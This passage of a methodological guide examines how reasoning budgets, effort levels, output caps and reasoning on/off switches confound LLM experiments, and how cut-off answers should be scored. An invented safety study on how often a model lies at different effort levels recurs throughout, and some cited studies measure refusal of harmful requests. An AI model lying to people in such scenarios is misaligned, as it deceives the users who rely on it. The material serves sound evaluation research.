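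The setting still works on Claude Haiku 4.5 and other models of that generation. Anthropic has deprecated it on the 4.6 models, and later models reject it with an error. The first of these, Claude Opus 4.7, came out on April 16, 2026, according to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*. Anthropic tells users to switch to effort levels, but notes that this changes behaviour. Claude reasons on every request with a fixed budget, but may skip reasoning on easy requests with effort levels. A study that ran an older Claude with a budget and a newer one at high effort would therefore have changed both the treatment and the model.

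OpenAI's `max_output_tokens` is an output cap that covers reasoning, visible text and some hidden formatting. If a response reaches the cap, OpenAI returns it with the status "incomplete", possibly with no visible text, and still charges for the reasoning. The company advises initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. Anthropic's `max_tokens` works the same way. A response that reaches it carries the stop reason "max_tokens", and Anthropic's *Troubleshooting thinking* notes that the text of such a response is often truncated or missing.

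### Forcing the end of reasoning

On open-weight models, researchers can enforce a reasoning limit themselves. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) describes one method, in which a small program counts the tokens generated since the reasoning began. When the count reaches the budget, the program sets the score of every next token to minus infinity, except for the marker that ends the reasoning, so the model has to produce the marker and then goes on to write its answer.

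Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, called this kind of intervention budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they appended the end marker and, optionally, the words "Final Answer:". To lengthen it, they suppressed the marker and appended "Wait". Lengthening the reasoning raised their model's score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, a gain of only two problems out of 30. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tried a similar procedure, which increased the average reasoning from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens but lowered accuracy. The forced restarts reopened parts of the problem that the model had already settled. Forced extra reasoning can therefore differ in kind from the reasoning a model does by itself.

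The words inserted to end the reasoning are also part of the treatment. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, describes halting the reasoning at a threshold and inserting a sentence that begins "Considering the limited time by the user". *REChart* (2026), a study of chart editing, inserts "Time is up." instead. Either could affect more than the length of the reasoning. A model told that time is short might choose the easiest response to a scenario, which in the invented study is often to lie. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) addresses this with a control condition that cuts the reasoning at the same point but inserts only the end marker. If the two conditions give the same results, the mention of time probably didn't matter.

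### Interrupted and planned reasoning

A model can't adjust its reasoning to a limit it hasn't been told about. In *S1Arena-MM* (2026), for instance, the models generated up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning per question without being told their budget, so the budgets "differ only in where one sample is cut". *ThinkJev* (2026) uses this to save computation by generating one chain of reasoning, cutting it at several points between 0 and 2,048 tokens, and reading off an answer at each. A separate run with the same random seed and a 256-token limit would have produced the same first 256 tokens, and so the same answer.

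This is a clean manipulation, because everything before the cut is identical. However, it tests the effect of interrupting a long chain of reasoning, which isn't the same as having the model complete a short one. A complete 300-token chain might compare two options and choose one, while the first 300 tokens of a 3,000-token chain might only restate the problem. In one of the invented group's scenarios, the cut could come just after the reasoning establishes that a lie would work and before it addresses who would be hurt. The group might then find more lying at 300 tokens than at 3,000, even though a brief but complete deliberation would have led to honesty.

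How much a limit reduces accuracy should also depend on how many tokens it cuts. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six models under hard budgets from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens and without a tight limit. Without a tight limit, average use ranged from 4,844 tokens (Gemini 3 Flash) to 18,099 (Qwen 3.6 Plus). Models that reasoned more concisely generally lost less accuracy as the budget shrank. A 4,000-token limit is therefore a much more severe treatment for some models than for others.

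### How closely models keep to a stated budget

A researcher who wants the model to plan short reasoning has to tell it the budget and hope that it complies. Most tested models comply poorly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) told the open-weight model R1 to finish within 100 tokens of a budget, which ranged from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. R1 didn't keep to the budgets, and its accuracy didn't correlate with them.

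Muennighoff and colleagues found that a token limit in the prompt kept their model within the intended range in only 40% of evaluation runs, compared with 100% for budget forcing. The model could not reliably count tokens, even after training to do so. When they limited the number of reasoning steps instead, the model took fewer but longer steps and used about as many tokens as before. Training can help in other cases, as in *BudgetThinker* (2025), which uses special control tokens and reinforcement learning to teach a model to follow a stated budget.

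Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured how closely models kept to token budgets stated in the prompt on grade-school mathematics problems. When told to use at most 256 reasoning tokens, Qwen3-8B used 433 on average and exceeded the budget on 82.5% of problems. It used 667 when the budget was 512, and 735 when it was 1,024. A larger Qwen3 model also overshot the tightest budget and undershot the loosest. Verma concludes that the prompt did not control the length of reasoning. This is right if control means meeting the budget, but quadrupling the budget still increased Qwen3-8B's reasoning by 70%. A stated budget can therefore work as a weak manipulation, as long as the researcher reports the tokens used rather than the tokens requested.

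Budgets sent through a provider's interface can fail in other ways. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether more reasoning reduces cognitive biases, such as anchoring on an irrelevant number. The study requested budgets of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens through a gateway and recorded how many reasoning tokens each model used on average:

| Model | Budget of 1,024 | Budget of 4,096 | Budget of 8,192 |
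|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 437 | 575 | 620 |
| GPT-5.1 | 116 | 118 | 118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,555 | 1,605 | 1,617 |
| Qwen3 (reasoning version) | 1,321 | 1,440 | 1,436 |

Only Claude stayed within the limit in every call, and its reasoning was rarely long enough to approach it. For GPT-5.1, the gateway converts a budget to an effort level, and all three budgets produced nearly the same amount of reasoning. R1 exceeded the smallest budget in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. Raising the budget eightfold increased reasoning by only 2% to 42%.

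Kraishan found no reliable decline in bias as reasoning increased. The study analysed the tokens that the models used, which covered a much narrower range than the requested budgets. Plotting bias against those budgets would have made the result look like strong evidence that eight times as much reasoning doesn't help. The finding leaves open whether 8,000 tokens of actual reasoning would reduce bias.

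### Raising effort under a fixed output cap

An output cap can greatly change a score without changing the model. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems and varied only the cap. An 8-token cap cut off every response, and the model scored 0.08%. It scored 51.55% at 256 tokens (59.2% of responses cut off), 92.04% at 512 tokens (3.0% cut off) and 93.18% at 1,024 tokens (0.2% cut off). In a separate run with reasoning switched on and a 256-token cap, the reasoning used up the whole cap on average, leaving no room for an answer, and accuracy was 8.4%.

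When two conditions share a cap, it can affect one more than the other. Let Rₑ be the number of reasoning tokens in a run at effort level e, Aₑ the number of visible tokens, and C the cap. Then

share of cut-off answers = P(Rₑ + Aₑ > C)

Raising the effort generally increases Rₑ, and on many Claude models Aₑ as well, while C stays the same, so more responses reach the cap. Anthropic warns that Claude is more likely to exhaust the cap at high effort and above, and recommends a cap of at least 64,000 tokens at xhigh and max. When responses run out of tokens, it suggests raising the cap or lowering the effort. In an experiment that compares effort levels, only raising the cap makes sense, because lowering the effort would change the condition.

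Even a large cap doesn't always prevent this. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven fairly small open-weight models with a cap of 32,000 tokens for reasoning and code together. For several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses reached the cap while still reasoning. Switching reasoning off could then match or beat leaving it on, because the model got as far as writing an answer. Stating a budget of 8,000 tokens in the prompt helped little with most models. Forcing the reasoning to end at a set limit worked better, and the best limit raised one NVIDIA model's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points. The researchers picked that limit after seeing the results, so the gain is somewhat optimistic.

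Such a comparison measures reasoning under a cap of 32,000 tokens shared with the answer, so it doesn't show that reasoning makes a model worse at programming. A reasoning limit avoids the problem only if it leaves enough tokens for the answer. In a pilot, Kraishan found that long reasoning truncated the visible answers until the study reserved extra tokens for them.

### Scoring cut-off answers

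Suppose, in another invented example, that a researcher runs 100 items at low and at max effort under the same output cap. At low effort 98 items finish, and 80% of those are right. At max effort only 70 finish, and 90% of those are right. (The figures are averages over repeated runs, so they can include fractions of an item.)

| Scoring rule | Low effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off answers count as wrong | 78.4% | 63% |
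| Only finished items count | 80% | 90% |
| Bounds: all cut-off answers wrong, or all right | 78.4% to 80.4% | 63% to 93% |

Max effort scores 15.4 points below low effort under one rule and 10 points above it under the other. The bounds give the range of possible scores if every item had finished. At max, 63 items are certainly right, and anywhere from none to all of the 30 cut-off items could have been right too. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from 17.4 points in favour of low to 14.6 in favour of max.

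Counting cut-off answers as wrong is appropriate for a company that will use the model under exactly this cap, since an answer that never arrives is useless to its customers. It misleads a researcher who wants to know whether more reasoning helps, because the cap caused the failures. Counting only finished items is more seriously flawed, though it looks fairer, because those items are not a random sample.

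The items that finish at max tend to be the easy ones. Suppose that the 70 items that finished at max are easy and the other 30 are hard, and that low effort also gets 90% of the easy items right, which makes 63. Low effort finishes 28 of the hard items and gets 15.4 of them right, for a total of 78.4 out of 98, or 80%, as in the example. The two settings do equally well on the 70 items that finished at both levels, so the apparent gain from 80% to 90% comes entirely from dropping the hard items at max.

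Comparing only items that finished under both settings would remove only part of this error, because runs on the same item also differ, and those that finish early tend to have gone well. Muennighoff and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers to the AIME problems until the reasoning fit within a given length, and found that accuracy fell as they allowed longer reasoning. They suggest that in short runs the model was on the right track from the start, while in long runs it had made mistakes and was backtracking. If so, an output cap removes many of the runs in which the model had made mistakes, and the finished runs overstate its accuracy.

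In safety studies, a seemingly strict rule for scoring cut-off responses can understate risk. Suppose the 30% lying rate at high effort in the invented group's study came from 150 lies in 500 runs, and that the grader recorded "no lie" for 100 cut-off runs because they had no answer to judge. The rate among the 400 finished runs is 37.5%. The rate for all 500 could be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on how many of the cut-off runs would have ended in a lie. Similarly, a test for dangerous capabilities that counts cut-off attempts as failures may make a model look safer at max effort than it is.

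*Sanzaru* (2026) is a real case where the choice of denominator matters, although its unfinished runs come from a time limit in the task. Teams of models play a game in which they must take the correct actions on a bomb. With reasoning off, Qwen 3.8 Flash succeeded in 44 of 216 episodes, took a wrong action in 97 and ran out of time in 75. With reasoning limited to 4,096 tokens, the counts were 66, 109 and 41. The paper concludes that limited reasoning got more teams to act but didn't make their actions more accurate, since wrong actions also rose. But as a share of the episodes that didn't time out, successes rose from 31% to 38%. That difference could easily be chance, and the additional teams that acted may have faced easier or harder episodes, so neither calculation shows whether accuracy improved.

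A cut-off response can still contain an answer. In Verma's run with a cap of 256 tokens, only 40.8% of responses finished but 51.55% were scored as right, so at least a tenth of all responses earned credit despite reaching the cap. Presumably the model had already stated the result and was still writing. Counting cut-off answers as wrong can therefore produce a different score from grading whatever text there is, and a study has to say which rule it used.

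Where the true score falls between the bounds depends on why the responses ran out of tokens. Verma's model needed only a few hundred more tokens, and most of its cut-off answers were right once it had them, so the true score was close to the upper bound. Twist and colleagues found that 94% of the responses that used up the cap while reasoning contained a repetitive loop, so more tokens would probably have rescued few of them. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes small Qwen models that sometimes never stopped reasoning and scored near zero without a forced ending. For such models, the lower bound is the better guess, and raising the cap would mostly produce more repetition.

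## Switching reasoning off

A reasoning switch looks like the cleanest way to manipulate reasoning, because it gives the model no number to overshoot and no level to interpret. The invented group could run its 500 scenarios with reasoning on and off and attribute any difference in lying to the reasoning. But researchers use "off" for four different states:

| State | What the model does | Example | Reported reasoning tokens |
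|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | It can't produce separate reasoning | Claude Sonnet 5 with `disabled` | None |
| Skipped | It could reason, but answers directly | Claude at low effort on a simple question | None |
| Hidden | It reasons, but the response leaves the text out | Claude Opus 5.5 with its default display | Some |
| Moved | It reasons in the visible answer | Qwen3 with reasoning off | None |

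Blocked and moved reasoning often occur together, since a model that can't reason separately can still work through the problem in its answer.

### What the vendors' switches do

OpenAI's API users turn reasoning off by setting the effort level to "none". According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a developer reference for the setting, a model at "none" does no reasoning. "None" is the default on GPT-5.1, and earlier models don't support it. "Minimal" is a separate level, and the documentation doesn't equate it with turning reasoning off. A study that reports results for GPT-5 with reasoning off therefore probably used "minimal" or a different model from the one it names.

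Google's lowest level for the Gemini 3 series is also called "minimal". Google writes that it matches "no thinking" for most queries, but that the model may still reason very briefly on complex tasks. At this level, the invented group's model could reason on hard scenarios but not on easy ones. A budget of 0 turns reasoning off on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash models, but that setting isn't available on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

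Some settings only hide the reasoning. Google's `includeThoughts` controls whether the response includes a summary of the reasoning, not whether the model reasons. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) lists setting this field to false among the ways it disabled reasoning. Any Gemini model that received only that change would still have reasoned. On newer Claude models, Anthropic's default display setting returns reasoning blocks with no text in them.

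Anthropic's switch is the value `disabled`, which most of its newest models reject. Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepts `between_tools` instead, which removes the reasoning before the response but keeps the short updates the model writes between tool calls. Anthropic's developer guide describes these updates as notes for the person watching the agent, not as reasoning, whereas Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings* states that under this setting "thinking only happens between tool calls". This difference doesn't matter in a test without tools, where the response contains only text. In an agent task, a note on what the model has found and what it will do next could easily serve some of the same functions as reasoning.

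The "on" condition can fail too. If a harness changes the switch between a tool call and the return of its result, Anthropic's system disables reasoning for that request without reporting an error. Older Claude models also didn't let users change the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, while reasoning was on. A study that ran its "off" condition at temperature 0 on one of these models would have changed the randomness along with the reasoning.

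### Why zero tokens doesn't prove that reasoning was off

Current Anthropic models can skip reasoning at any effort level, so a response without reasoning doesn't show that reasoning was off. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a study of effort settings, ran into this problem with a test request that didn't set an effort level. The response contained no reasoning block and reported zero reasoning tokens, but this didn't show whether the model had skipped reasoning or reasoning was disabled.

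More requests can settle the question if the problems are hard enough. Let s be the probability that a model with reasoning on skips it for a given problem. If n independent requests all report zero tokens, that result is

1 / sⁿ

times as likely with reasoning off as with reasoning on. In a larger set of calls to a Claude Sonnet model, *The Price of Thinking* found reasoning tokens in 141 of 150 calls at high effort, so s was about 0.06. On problems like those, three zeros in a row would be more than 4,000 times as likely with reasoning off. On questions so easy that the model skips reasoning 98% of the time, the same three zeros would be only 1.06 times as likely, which is almost no evidence. A positive count is much simpler to interpret, because it shows that reasoning was on for that request.

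### Models without an off switch

Several of the newest models no longer offer a way to turn reasoning off. As of early December 2026, vendors document the following:

| Model | What happens when a request turns reasoning off |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 | Error at every effort level |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Works at low, medium and high; error at xhigh and max |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | `disabled` always gives an error; `between_tools` works up to high |
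| Claude Sonnet 5 | Works |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6 Astra | Rejects "none" |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Doesn't support "none" or "minimal" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No off setting; the lowest level is low |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash | "Minimal" gives an error; the lowest level is low |

These entries apply to the APIs. In the Claude app, users can't turn reasoning off on Opus 5 or Haiku 5.5.

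A study that needs a no-reasoning baseline on one of these models must use the lowest level instead. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) therefore compared Gemini 3.1 Pro at high and low. The model still used about 198 reasoning tokens per step at low, so the paper calls the comparison a partial ablation, one that removes only some of the reasoning. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) chose Gemini 3 Flash over the larger 3.1 Pro because only the smaller model accepted "minimal". Even so, the paper describes its comparison as minimal against low reasoning. Both papers disclose the substitution, but a summary table that listed only "reasoning off" would mislead readers.

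The problem is worse for comparisons over time. Suppose a safety team measured lying with reasoning off on Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and now wants to add Opus 5.5, which it can run only with reasoning on. If the team uses low effort and finds more lying, the change could come from the model or from the reasoning. Also running Opus 5 at low effort would show how much lying changes between off and low on that model, but low may not mean the same amount of reasoning on Opus 5.5.

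Changing models can also turn reasoning on in a baseline meant to run without it. A request with no reasoning setting runs without reasoning on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic turned reasoning on by default in Sonnet 5. A team that updated only the model name in its code would compare an old model without reasoning to a new one with it.

Where the switch still exists, it can help the invented group distinguish the effect of reasoning from the other effects of effort. On Claude Sonnet 5, the group can compare low and high effort with reasoning off. If lying still rises by 12 points, separate reasoning isn't needed to produce the increase. On Opus 5, the group could turn reasoning off only at effort levels up to high.

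### Reasoning in the visible answer

Open models usually implement the switch in the chat template. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in Qwen3. With reasoning on, the model writes an opening marker, its reasoning, a closing marker and then the answer. With reasoning off, the template adds both markers with only blank lines between them, so the model starts at the point where its reasoning would have ended. The model has the same weights in both cases, and nothing prevents it from reasoning in the answer.

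Qwen3 often still reasons in its visible answers to mathematics problems when reasoning is switched off. In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B on the 2024 AIME. It scored 63% with reasoning on, using 11,394 tokens per answer, and 24% with reasoning off, using 4,062. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an earlier model of similar size with no reasoning mode, scored 7% using 1,729 tokens. Across three sizes of Qwen3 and three benchmarks, a separate judge model found reasoning in the visible text of 92% to 100% of the "off" responses.

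That last figure is less serious than it sounds, because a worked solution to a mathematics problem naturally contains reasoning, and the paper's example prompt asks the model to "reason step by step". For a fairer test, the researchers trained their own models from the same base. On 500 mathematics problems, a model trained only on direct answers scored 53% with 430 tokens per answer, while a model trained on both direct answers and answers with reasoning scored 77% with reasoning off and used 2,971 tokens. Learning to reason in one mode therefore changed what the model did in the other. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) similarly found that the command users can add to a question to turn reasoning off behaves like "a softened form of thinking".

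Further training can make a model with reasoning off behave more like one with reasoning on. When Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with reasoning off, its accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%, compared with 74% for the original model with reasoning on. Its answers also grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and words such as "wait" became ten times as common. The researchers then exaggerated the effect of the training by tripling the changes to the weights. In 51% of its responses, the resulting model wrote the marker that closes a reasoning block, although it had never opened one. The original model did this in none of its 1,260 responses with reasoning off.

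Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, estimated how much of such gains depends on this drift. They found a direction in the models' internal activity that separates reasoning on from reasoning off, and shifted the trained models' activity back along it. In nine trained versions of three open models, this removed 42% to 79% of the gain in accuracy. Shifting the untrained models' activity the other way reproduced most of the best trained version's gain. The evidence covers only small open models on competition mathematics, but it suggests a risk in comparing "off" scores between releases. A new version may score higher because it reasons more in its answers under the same switch.

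With reasoning disabled, Claude Opus 5 occasionally puts internal reasoning tags in its visible text, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* warns that telling the model not to think makes this more common. The model also sometimes writes a tool call as ordinary text, so the call never runs. An agent test could record this formatting fault as a failure to act, which would then be wrongly counted as an effect of missing reasoning. Agents can also cost more to run with reasoning off.

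A model can also reason through a tool. Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a "think" tool, which let it write down thoughts during a task. On simulated airline customer service, the model did significantly better with this tool and a well-designed prompt than with its built-in reasoning mode. Switching reasoning off therefore doesn't make an agent a no-reasoning baseline if it can still write notes, messages or plans.

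Researchers can measure whether a model with reasoning switched off reasons in its other output instead. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) measures how often Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash write visible text before the final answer, how relevant that text is to the question, and how often it contains an explicit inference. Human annotators checked the ratings without knowing which mode had produced the text. The coordination study with Gemini also switched reasoning off entirely on Google's open-weight model Gemma, and counted planning words in the agents' notes and messages, where planning could have moved.

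### On and off in the same model

A model with reasoning switched off may still reason in its visible answer. If this helps, it raises the "off" score, and the gap between the "on" and "off" conditions understates the effect of reasoning. A large gap is therefore fairly convincing evidence that reasoning helps, even without a control for visible reasoning. A gap near zero could mean that reasoning doesn't matter or that the model reasoned in both conditions.

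The largest gaps come from puzzles. *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) tested models on images of mazes. GPT-5.4 solved 12 at "none" and 85 at low, and GPT-5.5 went from 15 to 92, while raising the effort to medium added only a few more. On chains of logical relations, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gained 20.6 points from "none" to low. The reported reasoning-token count was zero at "none", which confirms that the switch worked, but the answers themselves could still have contained reasoning. Neither comparison isolates the effect of such visible reasoning, though in the maze test it would have to have been remarkably ineffective to account for the gap.

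Easier tests leave less room for reasoning to raise scores. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested models on 77 questions from the American law school admission test. Claude Opus 4 scored 98.7% with reasoning on and 90.9% with it off, and GPT-5 scored 98.7% and 93.5%. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, the gains from reasoning were only 2.5 and 3.4 points. The comparison doesn't measure what the models wrote before their answers, so the effect against a true no-reasoning baseline could be larger.

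Other studies found almost no effect, which is harder to interpret. *CT0* (2026) ran two large models on 171 cybersecurity subtasks. One solved 97 with reasoning on and 96 with it off, and the other solved 93 either way. The output cap also differed, at 65,536 tokens with reasoning on and about half that with it off, although the paper describes the conditions as differing only in reasoning. The models had up to five attempts to act on each subtask, which gave them plenty of opportunity to reason in visible text. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B failed to discount sources with impossible statistics whether reasoning was on or off, so switching it on doesn't fix the weakness. The paper argues that the weakness exists before any reasoning, but how well the result supports this depends partly on how directly the models answered with reasoning off.

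Studies disagree about how reasoning affects refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that reasoning changed the rate of non-compliance by at most 1.5 points in four models, though in Qwen3-32B, refusals without any explanation fell from 18.3% to 8.9%. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found that reasoning made Qwen3 answer harmful requests more often, raising the rate from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model. *SafeRBench* (2025) reported that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer and the smallest and largest ones riskier. Each paper compared the same models with reasoning on and off, so the switch alone can't explain the disagreement. The papers used different prompts and graders, and none held the amount of visible reasoning constant.

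One way to control for reasoning in the visible response is to ask for only the final answer. The neuropsychological study did this when it disabled reasoning, but it asked for written reasoning when reasoning was enabled, so the instructions changed together with the switch. The hypothetical group could avoid this by testing both free and answer-only responses with reasoning on and off, for four conditions in total. If lying with reasoning off depended on whether the model could write freely, visible reasoning would be a likely cause.

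### Answering with no written reasoning at all

The strictest baseline controls for visible reasoning directly by making the model answer immediately, with no text before the answer. Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, used this condition to measure a model's "time horizon", which is the time a person would need to solve math problems that the model gets right 50% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and time horizons had been doubling every nine months.

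Switching reasoning off doesn't remove all the additional computation. Greenblatt found that models did substantially better when the prompt repeated the problem, even though they still had to answer immediately. The repetition adds no information, so the model presumably uses the extra text to do more internal computation. Prompts of different lengths can therefore give a model different amounts of computation even with reasoning off. If models keep improving at this, a no-reasoning baseline on a new model will include problem-solving that an older model could do only by writing out its reasoning.

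## Defaults, hosts and gateways: which setting the model received

A research group's script may set effort to "high", but the request passes through several other programs on its way to the model. An evaluation framework usually rewrites the setting in the vendor's format. A gateway may rewrite it again and pick a host, whose software then passes the setting to the model or ignores it. If the script omits the setting, a default is used. Most of these changes cause no error, so the group could report a condition it didn't run.

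### What leaving a setting out means

When a request omits the effort level, the default it gets depends on the model. Anthropic sets the default to medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and to high on its other models that have effort levels. A team that changed only the model name, from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, would also lower the effort from high to medium. The same kind of upgrade from OpenAI's GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have turned reasoning off, because according to Microsoft, GPT-5.1 defaults to "none" and all earlier models default to medium.

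"We ran every model at its default" is even vaguer when the models come from several vendors. *Reasoning*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists default reasoning settings for users of the institute's evaluation framework, Inspect. They range from none for Mistral Medium 3.5 and low for Grok 4.3 to max for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Such lists of defaults can also be wrong. Inspect's list gives the default effort for GPT-5.1 as medium, but Microsoft gives it as "none". The list also describes Opus 4.7 as choosing its own effort, but Anthropic gives the default as high. For GPT-5.1, a single request without the setting should show which default is correct, because OpenAI's responses include the effort level. On newer OpenAI models, however, a harness can change the effort partway through a conversation, and the response field still shows the original level.

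In a conversation of several turns, another default determines whether the model can use its earlier reasoning. OpenAI makes reasoning from earlier turns available by default on GPT-5.6 models but not on earlier models. The June 2026 version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* described only the older behaviour, in which reasoning tokens disappear after each turn. Suppose the invented group runs a scenario over five turns, and the model plans a lie in its reasoning on the first. On the fifth turn, GPT-5.6 can consult that plan, while GPT-5.5 has only the visible messages to help it stay consistent. The group might find that GPT-5.6 lies more consistently and attribute the difference to the model's character instead of the default.

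The `reasoning.context` field in the response shows which behaviour applied. Even when earlier reasoning should be available, OpenAI's system removes it if the conversation moves to another model family. From GPT-6.2 on, it also removes reasoning when a harness edits something earlier in the history. A harness that shortens old tool results to save space would trigger this removal even if nobody had changed a reasoning setting.

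### Two requests that should be the same

One way to check a documented default is to run the model with the default level stated and again with it left out. If the documentation is right, the two conditions are identical and their results should differ only by chance. Software companies call this an A/A test. Yeabin Moon's *The Price of Thinking* contains one, although Moon designed the comparison to be between two contracts a customer might buy.

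The comparison ran Claude Sonnet 5 on the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME, with effort set to high in one condition and left out of the request in the other. Anthropic states that on this model the two produce "exactly the same behavior". On July 18, 2026, Moon sent each problem five times under each condition, as separate requests with no shared history and an output cap of 64,000 tokens. The parser, the scoring rules and the statistical plan were final before anyone looked at the results.

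| | Effort set to high | Effort left out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 139 of 150 (92.7%) | 137 of 150 (91.3%) |
| Mean cost per call | 8.03 cents | 7.00 cents |
| Median cost per call | 4.17 cents | 4.09 cents |
| 95th percentile of cost | 31.7 cents | 24.4 cents |
| Highest cost of a call | 58.7 cents | 53.3 cents |
| Cost per correct answer | 8.67 cents | 7.66 cents |
| Calls with reasoning tokens | 141 | 140 |
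| Calls using at least half the output cap | 7 | 4 |

The accuracy difference was 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2.7 to 4.7, so the study detected no difference. The cost difference was 1.03 cents per call, or about 15%, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.97 cents. That interval excludes zero, so the two supposedly identical conditions differed in cost by the usual statistical standard. Moon computed both intervals by drawing 30 problems at random with replacement, 10,000 times. Each draw kept all the calls for a problem together, because five calls on one problem provide much less information than five calls on different problems.

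The calls with effort explicitly set to high must have generated more tokens, because the price of reading the prompts can't explain the cost difference. Some whole calls cost only 0.065 cents, prompt included. The medians are nearly equal, so most of the difference comes from a few very long responses. Over 150 pairs of calls, the difference totals about $1.55, less than the cost of three calls at the highest price in the table. On problem 11, four of the five calls at explicit high gave cheap wrong answers, while the fifth reasoned long enough to cost 39 cents and got it right. With effort left out, all five calls gave the same cheap wrong answer. The one long call accounts for about a quarter of the total cost difference and half of the two-answer difference in accuracy.

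Chance therefore seems the most likely explanation. Even when the method works perfectly, a 95% interval misses the true value about one time in twenty, and it may miss more often with only 30 problems and such uneven costs. Call order is another possible explanation, because the request with explicit high entered the queue first in every pair. Moon acknowledges that the design can't separate the form of the request from its position or from short-term changes in the service. It isn't obvious how going first would make a model reason for longer, but random ordering would have removed the doubt.

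The documentation could also be wrong, and omitting the effort field could produce a slightly different prompt from setting it to high. This is easy to test with Anthropic's prompt cache, because changing the effort level normally prevents a request from reusing cached tokens, as described earlier. If a request with effort explicitly set to high can reuse tokens cached by a request without the field, the two prompts are almost certainly the same.

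Moon concludes that the two requests are distinct contracts, and warns against reading the result as evidence that high effort has no benefit. The wide accuracy interval supports this warning, but the defaults are a stronger reason for it. If they work as Anthropic describes, both conditions ran at high effort, so comparing them can't measure the benefit of high effort. The comparison does show how much two conditions that are probably the same can differ. If the invented group found 15% more spending at medium than at low on 30 problems, it would have little reason to believe that the effort level caused the difference.

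#### Probing the omitted setting

Before the main run, Moon compiled the documented defaults of seven models and sent 19 test requests to see whether the responses confirmed them.

| Model | Documented default | What the test request showed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Medium effort | The response reported medium: confirmed |
| Claude Fable 5 | High effort, reasoning always on | Reasoning present, and an error when asked to turn it off: reasoning confirmed, effort level not |
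| Claude Opus 4.8 | High effort, reasoning off | No reasoning: consistent, but not proof |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | High effort, model decides when to reason | No reasoning: ambiguous |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No effort setting | No reasoning: consistent |

Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 have the same default effort but opposite defaults for reasoning, so "Claude reasons by default" is not true of every Claude model. In the main run, Sonnet 5 reasoned in 140 of 150 calls that left effort out, which largely resolved the doubt about that model.

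The main run also included GPT-5.6 Terra, which solved 28 of the 30 problems at 2.3 cents per call, and Claude Fable 5, which solved all 30 at 21.6 cents per call. Moon labels both conditions "effort omitted", but the models ran at different effort levels, Terra at medium and Fable, according to its documented default, at high.

Moon assigned every call to one of five outcomes:

- a correct answer
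- a wrong answer
- no answer because the response used up the output cap
- no answer for another reason
- a failure by the provider, such as a timeout

A valid final answer counted as correct or wrong even if the response then reached the cap, which avoids the ambiguity about cut-off answers that affected Verma's scores. Wrong and missing answers stayed in the cost total because the customer pays for them. No call in the main run used up the cap. But in an earlier trial at high effort, repeated calls on a single problem had produced some cheap wrong answers and some responses that used all 64,000 tokens without answering. Counting both only as failures would have hidden this difference.

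### Defaults inside a product

Many studies of coding agents run the model through a finished product, which adds its own defaults. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends an effort level to the API with each request, and users can change that level. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to the product in March and April 2026. One, on March 4, lowered the default effort from high to medium because some users found that the model reasoned for so long that the program appeared frozen. Anthropic reversed this change on April 7 after complaints.

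On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the program clear it again on every following turn, so the model gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10. From April 16 to 20, an instruction in the system prompt limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final responses to 100. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

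For someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and never touched the effort setting, the dates overlap like this:

| Period in 2026 | Effort | Other change |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 4 | High | |
| March 4 to 25 | Medium | |
| March 26 to April 6 | Medium | Earlier reasoning lost after an idle hour |
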